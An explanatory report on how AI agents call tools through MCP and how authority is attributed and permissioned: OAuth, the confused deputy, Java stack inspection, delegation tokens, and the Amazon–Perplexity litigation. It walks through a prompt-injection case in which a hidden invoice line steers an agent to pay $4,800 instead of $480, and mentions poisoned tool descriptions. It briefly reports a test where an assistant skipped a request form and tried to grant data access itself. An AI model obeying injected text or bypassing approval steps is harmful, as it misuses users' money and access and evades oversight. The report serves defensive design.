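# Trust attribution and permission models for AI agents that call plugins and tools

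## How an AI agent calls a tool, and who takes part

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An application turns it into an AI agent by running it in a loop and giving it tools, which are functions outside the model that can search a mailbox, edit a file or move money. The application also carries out the model's tool calls, and the two together form the host agent. Many tools come in plugins, which are packaged sets of tools from another developer.

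Operating systems and web services have used rules for decades to control which program may call what, but those rules suit agents poorly. In ordinary software, a programmer decides the order of calls in advance, whereas an agent's model chooses each call while the task is running, based on a request in everyday language and any text it has read along the way. Several parties therefore influence a single call, and they may want different things. Attribution is the rule for deciding whose authority an action uses and whose name goes in the record. A permission model defines what each party's authority covers.

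In this example, Alice asks her assistant to pay a supplier's invoice of $480. The assistant reads the invoice with a mail plugin and pays with a payments plugin, which has permission to move up to $5,000. Both plugins work as their developers intended, but the invoice contains a hidden instruction to send $4,800 to another account.

### One call, step by step

The details of a call vary between products, but many products now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for how agents find and use tools. Its current revision dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol project (2026) aims to release the next one on 30 March 2027.

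Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three pieces of software that take part. The host is the application that Alice uses. It works with the model, keeps the conversation, and enforces consent and security policy. A tool server is a program that offers tools, either on Alice's machine or on the internet. A client is a component that the host creates to connect to one server, and it communicates only with that server. Alice's host runs two clients, one for mail and one for payments.

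A call begins with discovery, which Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the tool's arguments. The payments server might offer a tool named `send_payment`, with one field for the account and one for the amount. The host places these entries in the model's context, the text that the model works from. The model cannot inspect the tool's code, so it has to rely on the description.

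When the task seems to need a tool, the model writes a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments that follow the schema. This request is only text, so nothing has happened outside the model yet.

The host receives the request and can check it against a policy, or show it to Alice and wait for her approval. The specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but it does not require this step and leaves its design to the host's developer. If the host goes ahead, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message. If the server restricts access, the client includes a credential, which the model does not need to see.

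The server then runs the function and sends back a result, which may be text, an image or structured data. The host adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues, perhaps with another call. Errors usually reach the model the same way, so it can correct its arguments and try again.

Alice's errand takes at least two such rounds. In the first, the mail server returns the text of the invoice. In the second, the model generates a payment request, and the text it uses to choose the account and the amount now includes the invoice and its hidden line.

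MCP is designed so that the whole conversation stays with the host, and tool servers are not supposed to read it. This protects Alice's privacy, but the payments server receives a tool name, an account, an amount and a credential, and none of what Alice typed, so it cannot compare $4,800 with $480. The host has both figures, so any component that compares them must be part of the host or get them from it.

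### How many tools there are

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 public agent tools from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026). Stein searched GitHub and the Smithery registry for MCP servers published between November 2024 and February 2026, and kept the 19,388 of 73,338 candidates that were working entries with clearly defined tools.

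Stein also sorted the tools by what they do. Some read data, some analyse it, and "action" tools change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the sixteen months. Software work accounts for 67% of the tools, but the number of servers that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, so an assistant like Alice's is no longer unusual.

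Downloads measure installations, not calls, and Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers. The method also counts each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A language model sorted the tools, and human raters agreed with it on about 81% of the labels for reading, analysing and acting. The data exclude private tools inside companies, so the total is a lower bound. The shift towards action is large enough that most of these limitations don't undermine it, but the exact percentages are probably unreliable.

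Use of the protocol has also grown quickly. At the July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build clients and servers. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts the figure at over 400 million and describes it as a fourfold increase within the year.

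### The parties behind a call

A principal is a person, organisation, agent or program that a system can give authority to, restrict and hold to account. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals behind a tool call in five layers, numbered from zero.

| Layer | Party | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | Alice, who wants the invoice paid |
| 1 | Operator | The company that configures the assistant, selects its model and tools, and supplies credentials |
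| 2 | Orchestrator agent | The assistant, which interprets the request and chooses the calls |
| 3 | Sub-agents | None here; a helper agent that only read invoices would belong in this layer |
| 4 | Tool endpoints | The mail and payments servers, and the services behind them |

Legitimate authority starts with the human user, Alice. Every later action should trace back to something she delegated and stay within it, and she should be able to contest the action afterwards. The operator is a principal in its own right. Its policy may forbid what Alice asks for, and it may offer tools that Alice in particular has no right to use. The orchestrator gets no automatic trust. Sub-agents complicate this because each may have its own instructions, memory and credentials, and Alice may not know that they exist.

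The layers show who has authority over whom, but a real system can skip a layer or branch into several sub-agents at once. The table leaves out the supplier and whoever wrote the hidden line. This is correct for a ranking of authority, because nobody gave either of them any power over Alice's money, but their words still reach the model. The developer of the payments plugin has no separate row either, and appears in the review mainly as a possible adversary who misdescribes a tool. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) makes the related point that a typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that its trust relationships may cross organisational boundaries.

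### Proving identity and granting access

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. A payments service can be certain that a request came from Alice's assistant and still have no grounds for thinking that Alice wanted the payment. Surapani and colleagues add that a model's choice of a tool is only a proposal, and that another part of the system has to decide whether to authorize it.

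For remote servers, MCP handles authorization with OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act on someone's account without learning their password. OAuth distinguishes four roles. The resource owner is the person who owns the account, here Alice. The client is the program that wants access, here the MCP client inside her assistant. The resource server receives the requests and protects the account; in MCP, this is the tool server. The authorization server asks Alice for consent and issues the credential.

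That credential is an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to each request. Its scope is what the holder may do, such as reading files or sending mail. Its audience is the service that should accept it. The payments server, for example, should reject a token whose audience is the mail server. MCP uses bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so this check limits the damage from a leaked or stolen token.

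Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* describes roughly the following exchange. The client first sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and sends back where to find the authorization server's details and, ideally, which scopes the request needs. The client opens a browser window, where Alice approves the access. The authorization server returns a short code, and the client exchanges it for a token that it includes in every later request. If a later call needs a wider scope, the server refuses it and names the missing scope, which the client can then ask for.

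This exchange does not protect every MCP server, because authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output are not meant to use the exchange. They take credentials from their environment, meaning the settings and keys the machine makes available to them, and MCP prescribes no consent screen or audience check for them.

Least privilege means giving each party only the permissions its task requires. Under MCP, clients should follow this principle when they request scopes. For Alice's errand, the mail plugin needs permission to read one message but not to send any. The payments plugin needs $480 and one account number, so a standing limit of $5,000 exceeds what the task requires by $4,520. Ordinary scopes are too broad to set such narrow limits. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which permits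 sending mail but doesn't specify the recipient, the content or the user's intended task. A scope for sending payments has the same weakness.

### Tools as sources of text

So far we have described a tool as something a principal may or may not have access to, but it is also a source of text. This creates a difficulty with a mailbox, for example, because Alice decides who may read it but anyone who has her address can write to it.

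Surapani and colleagues handle this with two separate diagrams. The first traces authority from Alice through the operator and the assistant to the tool. The second traces information from documents, memories and tool results into the model's context and out again through later calls. Scopes and audiences belong only to the first diagram, but tool endpoints appear in both. The mail server, for example, is a target that requires permission in the first and an untrusted source in the second. A sound decision about a call would have to consult both diagrams, since the first shows what authority is available and the second shows whether the text that prompted the call should be allowed to trigger it.

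Prompt injection exploits the second. It is text in something the agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This can happen because the operator's instructions, Alice's request, the tool descriptions and the invoice all reach the model as text in one context. A host can label the parts, but a label does not force the model to treat the invoice only as material to read. The hidden line harms Alice only if the model follows it, in which case whoever wrote the invoice is in effect using her authority. That is why the review classes prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a flaw in the model. Computer security has an older term, "confused deputy", for a program misled in this way.

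The text can also come from a tool's description, which enters the context before any call takes place and in which a dishonest developer can plant instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a survey in which Ox Security, a security vendor, found prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions in 22% of the MCP servers it had flagged as suspicious. The survey therefore gives no rate for MCP servers as a whole. The comment from Ox's research lead, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, is more useful here than the percentage: "The agent already has the permissions it needs."

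### What the payment leaves open

Suppose the model follows the hidden line. The client sends the payments server a well-formed request for $4,800. The token is genuine, its scope covers payments, and its audience is the right server. The amount is under $5,000. If nobody looks at the request before it goes out, the payment succeeds.

This action is hard to attribute to any one party. The money is Alice's and the token represents her consent, but she asked for something else. A stranger supplied the account and the amount, the model wrote the request, and the operator's software sent it.

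It is unclear who may permit the transfer. Alice approved the use of a payments plugin, which is not the same as approving this transfer, and the operator chose to offer her the plugin. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask industry the more general open question of how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict, at deployment, which actions it will need.

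The same draft raises the question of how an organisation can trace an agent's actions to a human authorization in a way that nobody can later deny. If the payments server has only the `tools/call` message, it can log a valid token, an account number and the figure $4,800. The invoice and Alice's request for $480 are in the host's copy of the conversation, if the host has kept one.

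## Whose action a tool call is

A log entry that records a valid token, an account number and a $4,800 payment does not show whose action the payment was. Programmers faced this problem long before AI agents, because almost every program calls code that somebody else wrote. When one piece of code acts for another, the system has to decide whose action it is and whose permissions to check. It can choose the host program, the module that does the work, everyone involved in the call, or a compound principal such as "the assistant acting for Alice".

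### Charging the host program

Android gives permissions to whole apps, so when a user lets a weather app read the phone's location, all the code inside the app can read it. Many developers earn money by including another company's advertising library, which runs as part of the app. The library can then read the location too, although the user only agreed to the weather app, and Android cannot tell the library's requests from the app's own. Similarly, a script that a web page loads from another site runs with the page's rights.

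Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe the same situation one level down. A Java program runs inside a virtual machine, a program that executes Java code and stands between it and the operating system. The operating system treats the virtual machine as a single process and attributes every request to one principal, often the user who started it. If the virtual machine is running code from five companies, the operating system cannot identify which company's code requested to open a file.

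This rule is easy to apply, and it gives the host's developer a reason to choose libraries carefully. However, the host must have every permission that any of its parts needs, and each part can then use all of them.

A tool server on the user's own machine usually runs under the user's account and can open whatever the user can open, regardless of which tools it offers. If Alice's mail plugin ran locally, it could read her tax returns, and the operating system would treat this as Alice reading her own files. Bühler and colleagues, as cited by Surapani and colleagues, found that MCP servers often run with broad access to the host machine. They propose restricting these servers with written access policies.

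### Charging the module

A Unix program normally inherits the identity of whoever starts it. If the owner of the program file sets a marker called the setuid bit, the program runs with the owner's rights instead. The usual example is the program for changing a password. An ordinary user must not be able to edit the system's password file, but does need to change one entry in it. The password program belongs to the administrator and has the setuid bit, so it can make that one change for any user.

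This lets a party with few rights get a narrow service from a program with many, as long as the program restricts which requests it carries out. A remote tool server with its own service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, relies on the same arrangement. For example, the bank behind a payments server might receive requests only under the server's account, so the server would have to determine which customers may request which payments.

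*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how an arrangement of this kind failed about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's programmers had altered the compiler to collect statistics about which language features people used and write them to a file called (SYSX)STAT. So that it could write there, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called (SYSX)BILL.

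A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file for writing because the compiler had a licence for its home directory. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Hardy had trouble saying what the mistake was. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody added the licence. To foresee the problem, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

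The obvious repairs don't work well either. Restricting the compiler to the customer's directory would stop customers who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking every name in SYSX would stop people who were entitled to write there, and the directory did not have that name when the programmer wrote the code. Blocking only the billing file's name would leave the directory's other sensitive files unprotected, and somebody would have to change the compiler to protect each new one.

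Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. It was meant to use its own licence for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output, but a request to open a file contained only a name. The operating system therefore accepted whichever authority was sufficient. (A setuid program differs slightly, because its owner's rights replace the caller's instead of adding to them, but it can make the same mistake with a file name that a caller supplies.)

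Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one of its two authorities before making a request. If the compiler had chosen the customer's authority, its attempt to open the billing file would have failed. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and other things besides files needed protection. The rule for opening a file had also been growing, and the last time Hardy wrote it down, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He concluded that the customer should hand the compiler a capability, a reference that both identifies the file and carries the right to write to it.

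The problem is harder for an AI agent than for the compiler. The compiler received the file name as a separate argument, so a programmer could find the line where it should switch from its own permissions to the user's. In Alice's assistant, her request and the invoice share one context, so no line of code marks where the assistant stops acting on her words and starts acting on the invoice's.

Web browsers have a similar weakness, called cross-site request forgery. A browser attaches a user's login cookie to requests for a site, so a hostile page could make the browser send a request that the site would accept as the user's own.

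*Permission Re-Delegation* (Felt et al., 2011) provides some evidence of how common the problem is on Android, where an app with a permission may perform a task for another app that lacks it. More than a third of the 872 apps in the study both held permissions and had components that other apps could call. Those apps were at risk but not necessarily vulnerable, since a component may check its callers properly. The researchers also built working attacks on several of Android's built-in system apps, which is more convincing because the developers of those apps presumably knew the platform's rules well.

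Felt and colleagues proposed that the operating system should reduce an app's permissions after it receives a message from a less privileged app. An app that could read the location would lose that ability while serving an app that could not. This amounts to attributing the action to the caller as well as to the app that performs it.

### Charging everyone in the call

Java's designers needed a rule like this because early web browsers ran downloaded Java code in the same process as trusted library code. Their solution uses the call stack, the list of procedures that have started but not finished. When one procedure calls another, the virtual machine adds an entry, called a frame, for the new procedure and removes it when that procedure returns. The virtual machine can identify which code each frame is running and, if the code is digitally signed, who signed it.

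Before a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, the library calls a check on the resource in question. Wallach and Felten give the algorithm that Netscape, Microsoft and Sun all used. It starts at the newest frame and works back towards the oldest, and at each frame it does the following:

1. If the local policy forbids this frame's code to use the resource, refuse.
2. If this frame has explicitly enabled its privilege for the resource, allow.
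3. If this frame has explicitly disabled that privilege, refuse.
4. Otherwise, move to the next older frame.

If the search reached the end of the stack without a decision, Netscape refused the request, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it.

Venners, in *Security*, illustrates the check with an untrusted object called Stranger that tries to read the file `answer.txt` through two trusted objects, Friend and TextFileDisplayer. Stranger calls Friend, Friend calls TextFileDisplayer, and TextFileDisplayer calls the library. The check approves both trusted frames but refuses access when it reaches Stranger's frame. A caller without permission therefore can't get access by going through a program that has it, a protection Tymshare's billing file lacked.

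But the check would also have stopped the compiler from writing its statistics, since customers had no right to write to that file either. Trusted code often has to do something that its caller is not allowed to do. For example, an application with no access to font files may still need a system utility to use them to display a document. The second step of the algorithm allows this. In Sun's version of Java, the programmer puts the operation inside a call to `doPrivileged`. The search then stops at the frame that made the call, without examining older ones, so the action counts as the trusted module's own.

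Under this scheme, a programmer could have fixed Tymshare's compiler by putting `doPrivileged` around the code that writes the statistics and leaving the debugging code alone. The programmer still has to choose the right lines to wrap. If a privileged block opens a file whose name came from the caller, the caller can again use the module's authority on a file of its choosing, and the stack check will allow it.

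Java no longer uses this mechanism. Its developers deprecated the Security Manager, which applied the checks, in Java 17 (2021) and permanently disabled it in Java 24 (2025). Browsers had by then stopped running downloaded Java programs, which were the main reason for having it. Few server applications used it, and the developers had to maintain permission checks throughout the library to support them.

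The checks were also easy to break. Some of Java's own library code took shortcuts that depended on which method had called it, so a programmer who added a harmless-looking wrapper could make that code check the wrong frame. Comments in a few of these places warned programmers not to reorganise the code. These complaints are mostly about overhead and fragility, and they don't settle whether attributing an action to every caller is a good rule.

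The rule has a more basic limitation for agents because a frame disappears when its procedure returns. Alice's mail plugin finishes before the assistant asks for a payment, so a stack check on the payment would not find the plugin. The invoice would never have had a frame, because it is data, not code. The check covers only calls, so it would miss the hidden line, which affects the payment without calling anything.

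The closest agent design is a policy that allows a call only if the user, the operator and the agent each have permission for it. This stops a user from using the agent to reach a tool she could not use directly. But a tool server with many users must always hold every permission that any of them might need, or the policy will also refuse legitimate requests.

### Naming a compound principal

Stack inspection relies on a virtual machine that can inspect the whole stack. When a request travels between computers, the receiving machine has only the message and any credentials sent with it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi, Burrows and Wobber, 1992) addresses this with a small formal logic for stating who claims what on whose behalf. Wallach and Felten use a version of this logic to explain Java's stack inspection.

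The logic's basic statement is "A says s", where A is a principal and s is a claim such as Ok(T), meaning that access to resource T should go ahead. "Says" is a technical term that applies to programs and cryptographic keys as well as people. The claim s can be false, and it follows from "A says s" only if A has the authority to make it.

One principal can also speak for another, which the logic writes as A ⇒ B. This means that if A makes a statement, we may assume that B supports it too, so A has at least as much authority as B. The relation passes along a chain. Java's virtual machine assumes that a running frame speaks for its code, and a valid digital signature shows that the code speaks for its signer:

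Frame ⇒ Code and Code ⇒ Signer, therefore Frame ⇒ Signer.

Suppose the local policy allows the signer to use T, written Signer ⇒ T. The chain then extends to Frame ⇒ T. If the frame says Ok(T), then T says Ok(T). A resource may permit access to itself under a basic axiom of the logic, so the system allows the operation.

"Speaks for" is a strong relation because it covers every statement within the authority. If the payments server accepts that the assistant speaks for Alice about payments, it must treat the assistant's request for $4,800 as hers, regardless of what she typed. A bearer token creates roughly this relation for whoever holds it, within the token's scope.

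Quotation is weaker because "A quoting B says s" means only that A says that B says s. Wallach and Felten point out that this does not guarantee that B said anything. The receiver has to consider both how far it trusts A to report accurately and what B is entitled to ask for.

Wallach and Felten use quotation to translate the call stack into the logic. If frame F1 enables access to T and calls F2, which calls F3, then F3 holds the statement "F2 quoting F1 says Ok(T)". The system accepts a statement of this form only if every principal named in it speaks for T, so it rejects the statement if even one frame in the chain is untrusted.

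They prove that their procedure for checking such statements is equivalent to Java's stack inspection, and that it never allows an access the logic does not support. They also believe that it never refuses an access the logic supports, but they have no complete proof.

The translation lets a program pass the accumulated statements as an extra argument with each call, a technique Wallach and Felten call security-passing style. The receiver does not need to inspect the caller's stack, so the method also works for calls between machines.

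Lampson and his colleagues distinguish quotation from "A for B", which means that A is acting on B's behalf. A can quote anyone, but "A for B" requires B to have delegated authority to A beforehand. "A for B" is also a separate principal, so the owner of a resource can give it its own permissions. For example, a bank could let Alice move any amount but limit "the assistant for Alice" to $500.

The modern equivalent is an on-behalf-of token, which names both the user and the agent. Surapani and colleagues go further and represent each tool call with an ordered chain of all the principals behind it, along with the operation, its target and arguments, the delegated scope, the context and the provenance evidence. They intend this notation for comparing systems, not as a formal logic.

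### Alice's payment under the four rules

| Rule | Earlier system | Agent design | Who must be allowed to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the host | Advertising libraries in Android apps | Local tool server with the user's rights | Alice |
| Charge the module | Unix setuid programs | Remote tool server with its own service account | The payments plugin |
| Charge everyone | Java stack inspection | Policy that checks user, operator and agent together | Alice, the assistant and the plugin |
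| Charge a compound principal | "A quoting B" and "A for B" | On-behalf-of token | The assistant acting for Alice |

All four rules allow the $4,800 transfer. Alice may spend her own money, the plugin may move up to $5,000, and Alice has authorized the assistant to make payments for her. Requiring all three to have permission changes nothing, because they all do. A lower limit, such as the $500 in the bank example, would help, but it would work equally well under any of the rules. The only party without a right to Alice's money is whoever wrote the hidden line, so to refuse the transfer, the system would have to attribute the call to that person, which requires knowing which text led to the call.

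### Permission, blame and the record

The choice between the rules still matters because a system uses attribution for more than permission. After something goes wrong, people want to know who is to blame, and they need a record that lets them find out. Permission, blame and records can require different answers about whose action a tool call was.

In Hardy's story, the operating system treated the compiler as the principal whose permissions it should check. The compiler is a poor candidate for blame, since its code did what its programmer intended. Better candidates are the customer who typed the name of the billing file and perhaps whoever granted the compiler such a broad licence. A log showing only that the compiler wrote to the billing file would be accurate but would not help anyone find that customer.

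For Alice's payment, it is reasonable to check permission against "the assistant for Alice", because the assistant acts with that authority. Alice asked for a payment of $480, so it would be unreasonable to blame her. The author of the hidden line committed the fraud, and the operator might bear some responsibility for an assistant that obeys text in invoices. The record has to list more parties than are needed to check permission or assign blame, because an investigator cannot know in advance which of them will matter.

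A compound principal is therefore more useful than it appears from the table. With one, the bank would have known that software made the request and whose software it was, although the payment would still have gone through. If the record shows only Alice, her bank may reasonably assume that she sent the money herself.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

US courts now face the question of whether an agent with a user's login is legally that user. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, which has an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf and for refusing to stop when Amazon asked.

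Amazon's main claim relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law that prohibits accessing computers without authorization, so the outcome depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. MLex's *Amazon files reply supporting injunction in US case against Perplexity AI* (2025) summarises a December 2025 filing in which Amazon argued that the agent exists on Perplexity's system, and that the agent sends and receives the data even if the data passes through the customer's computer.

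In March 2026 a federal district court agreed that Amazon was likely to win and temporarily barred the assistant from customers' accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026) explains that if a website forbids agents, an agent that keeps using accounts there may break the law even with the account holder's permission. This resembles requiring everyone involved in the call to have permission, because the customer's right to use the account is not enough if the agent's maker has no such right.

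The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect. According to Stockopedia's report of the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked whether an AI agent ever has intent, which the law requires.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity, in the first federal appeals decision on the subject. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the customer's browser communicates with Amazon, and the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions about where to navigate. On the record before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so the court held that the customer was the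 one who accessed the site.

Legally, the assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon, because the law applies to persons. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour, because they worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to prosecution. They reached the same result under a broader California law, which also covers a person who causes the access.

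The ruling makes attribution depend partly on the data's route. If a different agent ran entirely on its maker's servers and logged in to Amazon from there, a court might find that the maker had accessed the site, even if the customer, password and order were the same. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, observes that the opinion invites courts to examine what a provider does to help its users. He expects that a provider could become the legally relevant actor if its involvement crosses a threshold that nobody has yet defined.

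The court also limited its ruling to who "accessed" Amazon's computers. It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers compensation for harm, and said Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with customers. Goldman asks what this means for those customers, who might face claims themselves if the law treats the agent's access as theirs.

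Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling relied heavily on facts about how the software works.

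Amazon also began to block Muse, an assistant from Meta. Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon was relying on its contract with the customer, as the appeals court had said it could. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said when it launched Muse that the agent can use passwords from secure storage but cannot see them.

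Meta's answer addresses password safety but not the objection about identification. An agent can log in without seeing the password and still look exactly like the customer to Amazon. Amazon wants to know when it is dealing with "Muse for Alice" instead of Alice, so it can decide separately whether to admit each.

At a hearing on 20 November 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judge indicated that at least one claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim avoids the hard question of whether a company is responsible for its agent's actions, since it can be responsible for its employees' actions either way. On 1 December, the judge trimmed the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims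 Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

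## Permissions attached to identities

Amazon could admit Alice but turn away "Muse for Alice" only if it kept separate permissions for the two. Most computer systems store permissions this way, under the name of a principal. The system identifies the principal making a request, looks up what that principal may do, and allows or refuses the request.

### The access matrix and the models that followed

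In 1971 Butler Lampson, who later co-wrote the "speaks for" logic, described permissions as a table called an access matrix. Each row is a principal, each column is a resource, and each cell lists what that principal may do with that resource. Part of Alice's matrix might look like this:

| | Mailbox | Bank account | Tax returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | read, send | view, pay | read, edit |
| Alice's accountant | | view | read |
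| Mail plugin | read | | |
| Payments plugin | | pay up to $5,000 | |

A large company's matrix would have millions of cells, most of them empty, so systems store only the filled ones. An access control list is the matrix column for one resource, and the system keeps it with that resource. The list for Alice's bank account has three entries.

Lists of names are easy to check but tedious to maintain. When an employee changes jobs, an administrator has to find and edit every list with her name on it. Later models replace the names with more general conditions. Role-based access control gives permissions to a role, such as "bill payer", and assigns the role to people or programs. Attribute-based control uses facts about the principal, the resource and the request. Relationship-based control follows links between people and things, so an employee might be able to open a file because her team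 owns the folder it is in.

| Model | Rule for the payments plugin |
|---|---|
| Access control list | The payments plugin may send up to $5,000 from Alice's account. |
| Role-based | Any program with the role "bill payer" may send up to $5,000. |
| Attribute-based | A payments program may send up to $5,000 if its user signed in within the last hour. |
| Relationship-based | A program may send up to $5,000 from an account if the account's owner installed it. |

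Roles tend to become too broad. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, attributes this to old technology, poor design and permissions piling up over time. A person may never notice a permission she no longer needs, but an agent is more likely to find and use such a permission because it may try several routes to its goal.

Attributes can change during a task, so they suit agents better. Booth and colleagues are considering an attribute-based standard, Next Generation Access Control, which represents a policy as a graph of users, objects and attributes and can update it in response to events. For example, a policy could remove an agent's right to send mail once the agent has opened a confidential file.

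### Which identity the agent uses

All four models start by looking up a principal, so the access decision depends on how the agent signs in. It can use the user's own credentials, a service account that many users share, or its own identity, which the system links to a user.

The quickest way to give an agent access to Alice's account is impersonation, in which the agent uses her password, her session cookie or a token that identifies only her. The service receives no information about the agent, so it gives the agent all of Alice's permissions. It cannot, for example, set a lower payment limit for the agent than for Alice, or block the agent from her tax returns while still letting her see them.

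The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat from agents today. Members of the foundation, which maintains standards for online login, report that private equity firms investigating possible acquisitions have assistants read email and documents under partners' logins, and that insurers have agents decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. The foundation doesn't name the firms or estimate how many do this.

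Impersonation also weakens the tools that companies use to detect stolen accounts, because those tools rely on each credential belonging to one person with fairly steady habits. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) points out that if an injected instruction makes an agent export a customer list at two in the morning, the logs record an employee using access that she legitimately has. An employee who shares her login with an agent can also plausibly blame the agent for something she did herself.

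Running an agent on the user's own machine, under her account, has much the same effect. According to NIST, many developers prefer this setup because it is convenient. NIST also warns about elicitation, an MCP feature for requesting more information from the user during a task. Such a request could be for her password, which would let a properly identified agent impersonate her. MCP's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

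An operator can create a service account for the agent instead of having it use someone's login. If all users share the account, every request reaches the resource under the same name. The resource can block actions the account isn't permitted to take, but it can't apply different rules to different users. The account therefore needs every permission any user might need, and the agent becomes a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

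This can go wrong without an attacker. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that a deadline was the next day. The assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant access directly. Under a shared administrator account, such an attempt could succeed, and the log would attribute it to that account. SC Media's *Why AI Agents Need an Identity Model, Not Just an API Key* gives a typical log entry, "agent-service-account called expenses-api", which doesn't identify the user whose expenses the agent was processing.

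The remaining option is delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and each request also carries the user's. OAuth Token Exchange, a standard published in 2020, supports this. The agent sends the authorization server a token for Alice and a credential of its own. The server returns a new token that identifies Alice in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent in the `act` (actor) field. A service that receives this token can give the agent a lower limit than Alice's, or block the agent without locking her out.

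Delegation takes more work, because each service has to read the `act` field and apply rules to it. A service that ignores the field will treat the agent as Alice. Delegation is also harder to arrange for consumers than for employees, since a shop or bank has little control over which agents its customers use. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of developing credentials that tie an agent to its user.

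Some agents don't act for any particular user. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that every agent have its own identity and also carry a person's identity when it does a task for that person. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the business, so it would run under its own name, with permission to read the queue and change only routing and labels. An agent that changes servers for an engineer would also carry the engineer's identity. Thakker would let it propose changes, which would go through the same review as a human's. Narrow permissions matter most for the ticket agent because strangers write the tickets it reads.

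### The intersection rule

When a request carries two identities, the system needs a rule for combining their permissions. Thakker's rule is that the agent may do only what both it and the user may do. Adding the needs of the task gives a stricter version:

allowed actions = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's rights

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so an action has to appear in all three sets. Suppose that an assistant serves a whole company and Alice asks it to pay a bill that arrived by email:

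- Alice's rights = {read mail, send mail, pay bills, read tax returns}
- Assistant's rights = {read mail, send mail, pay bills, read payroll}
- Task's rights = {read mail, pay bills}

The first two sets share three actions: reading mail, sending mail and paying bills. The assistant cannot read Alice's tax returns, and she cannot use it to read the payroll because she has no right to read the payroll herself. The task's set does not include sending mail, which leaves {read mail, pay bills}. For rights with a limit, such as a maximum payment, the rule takes the lowest of the three limits.

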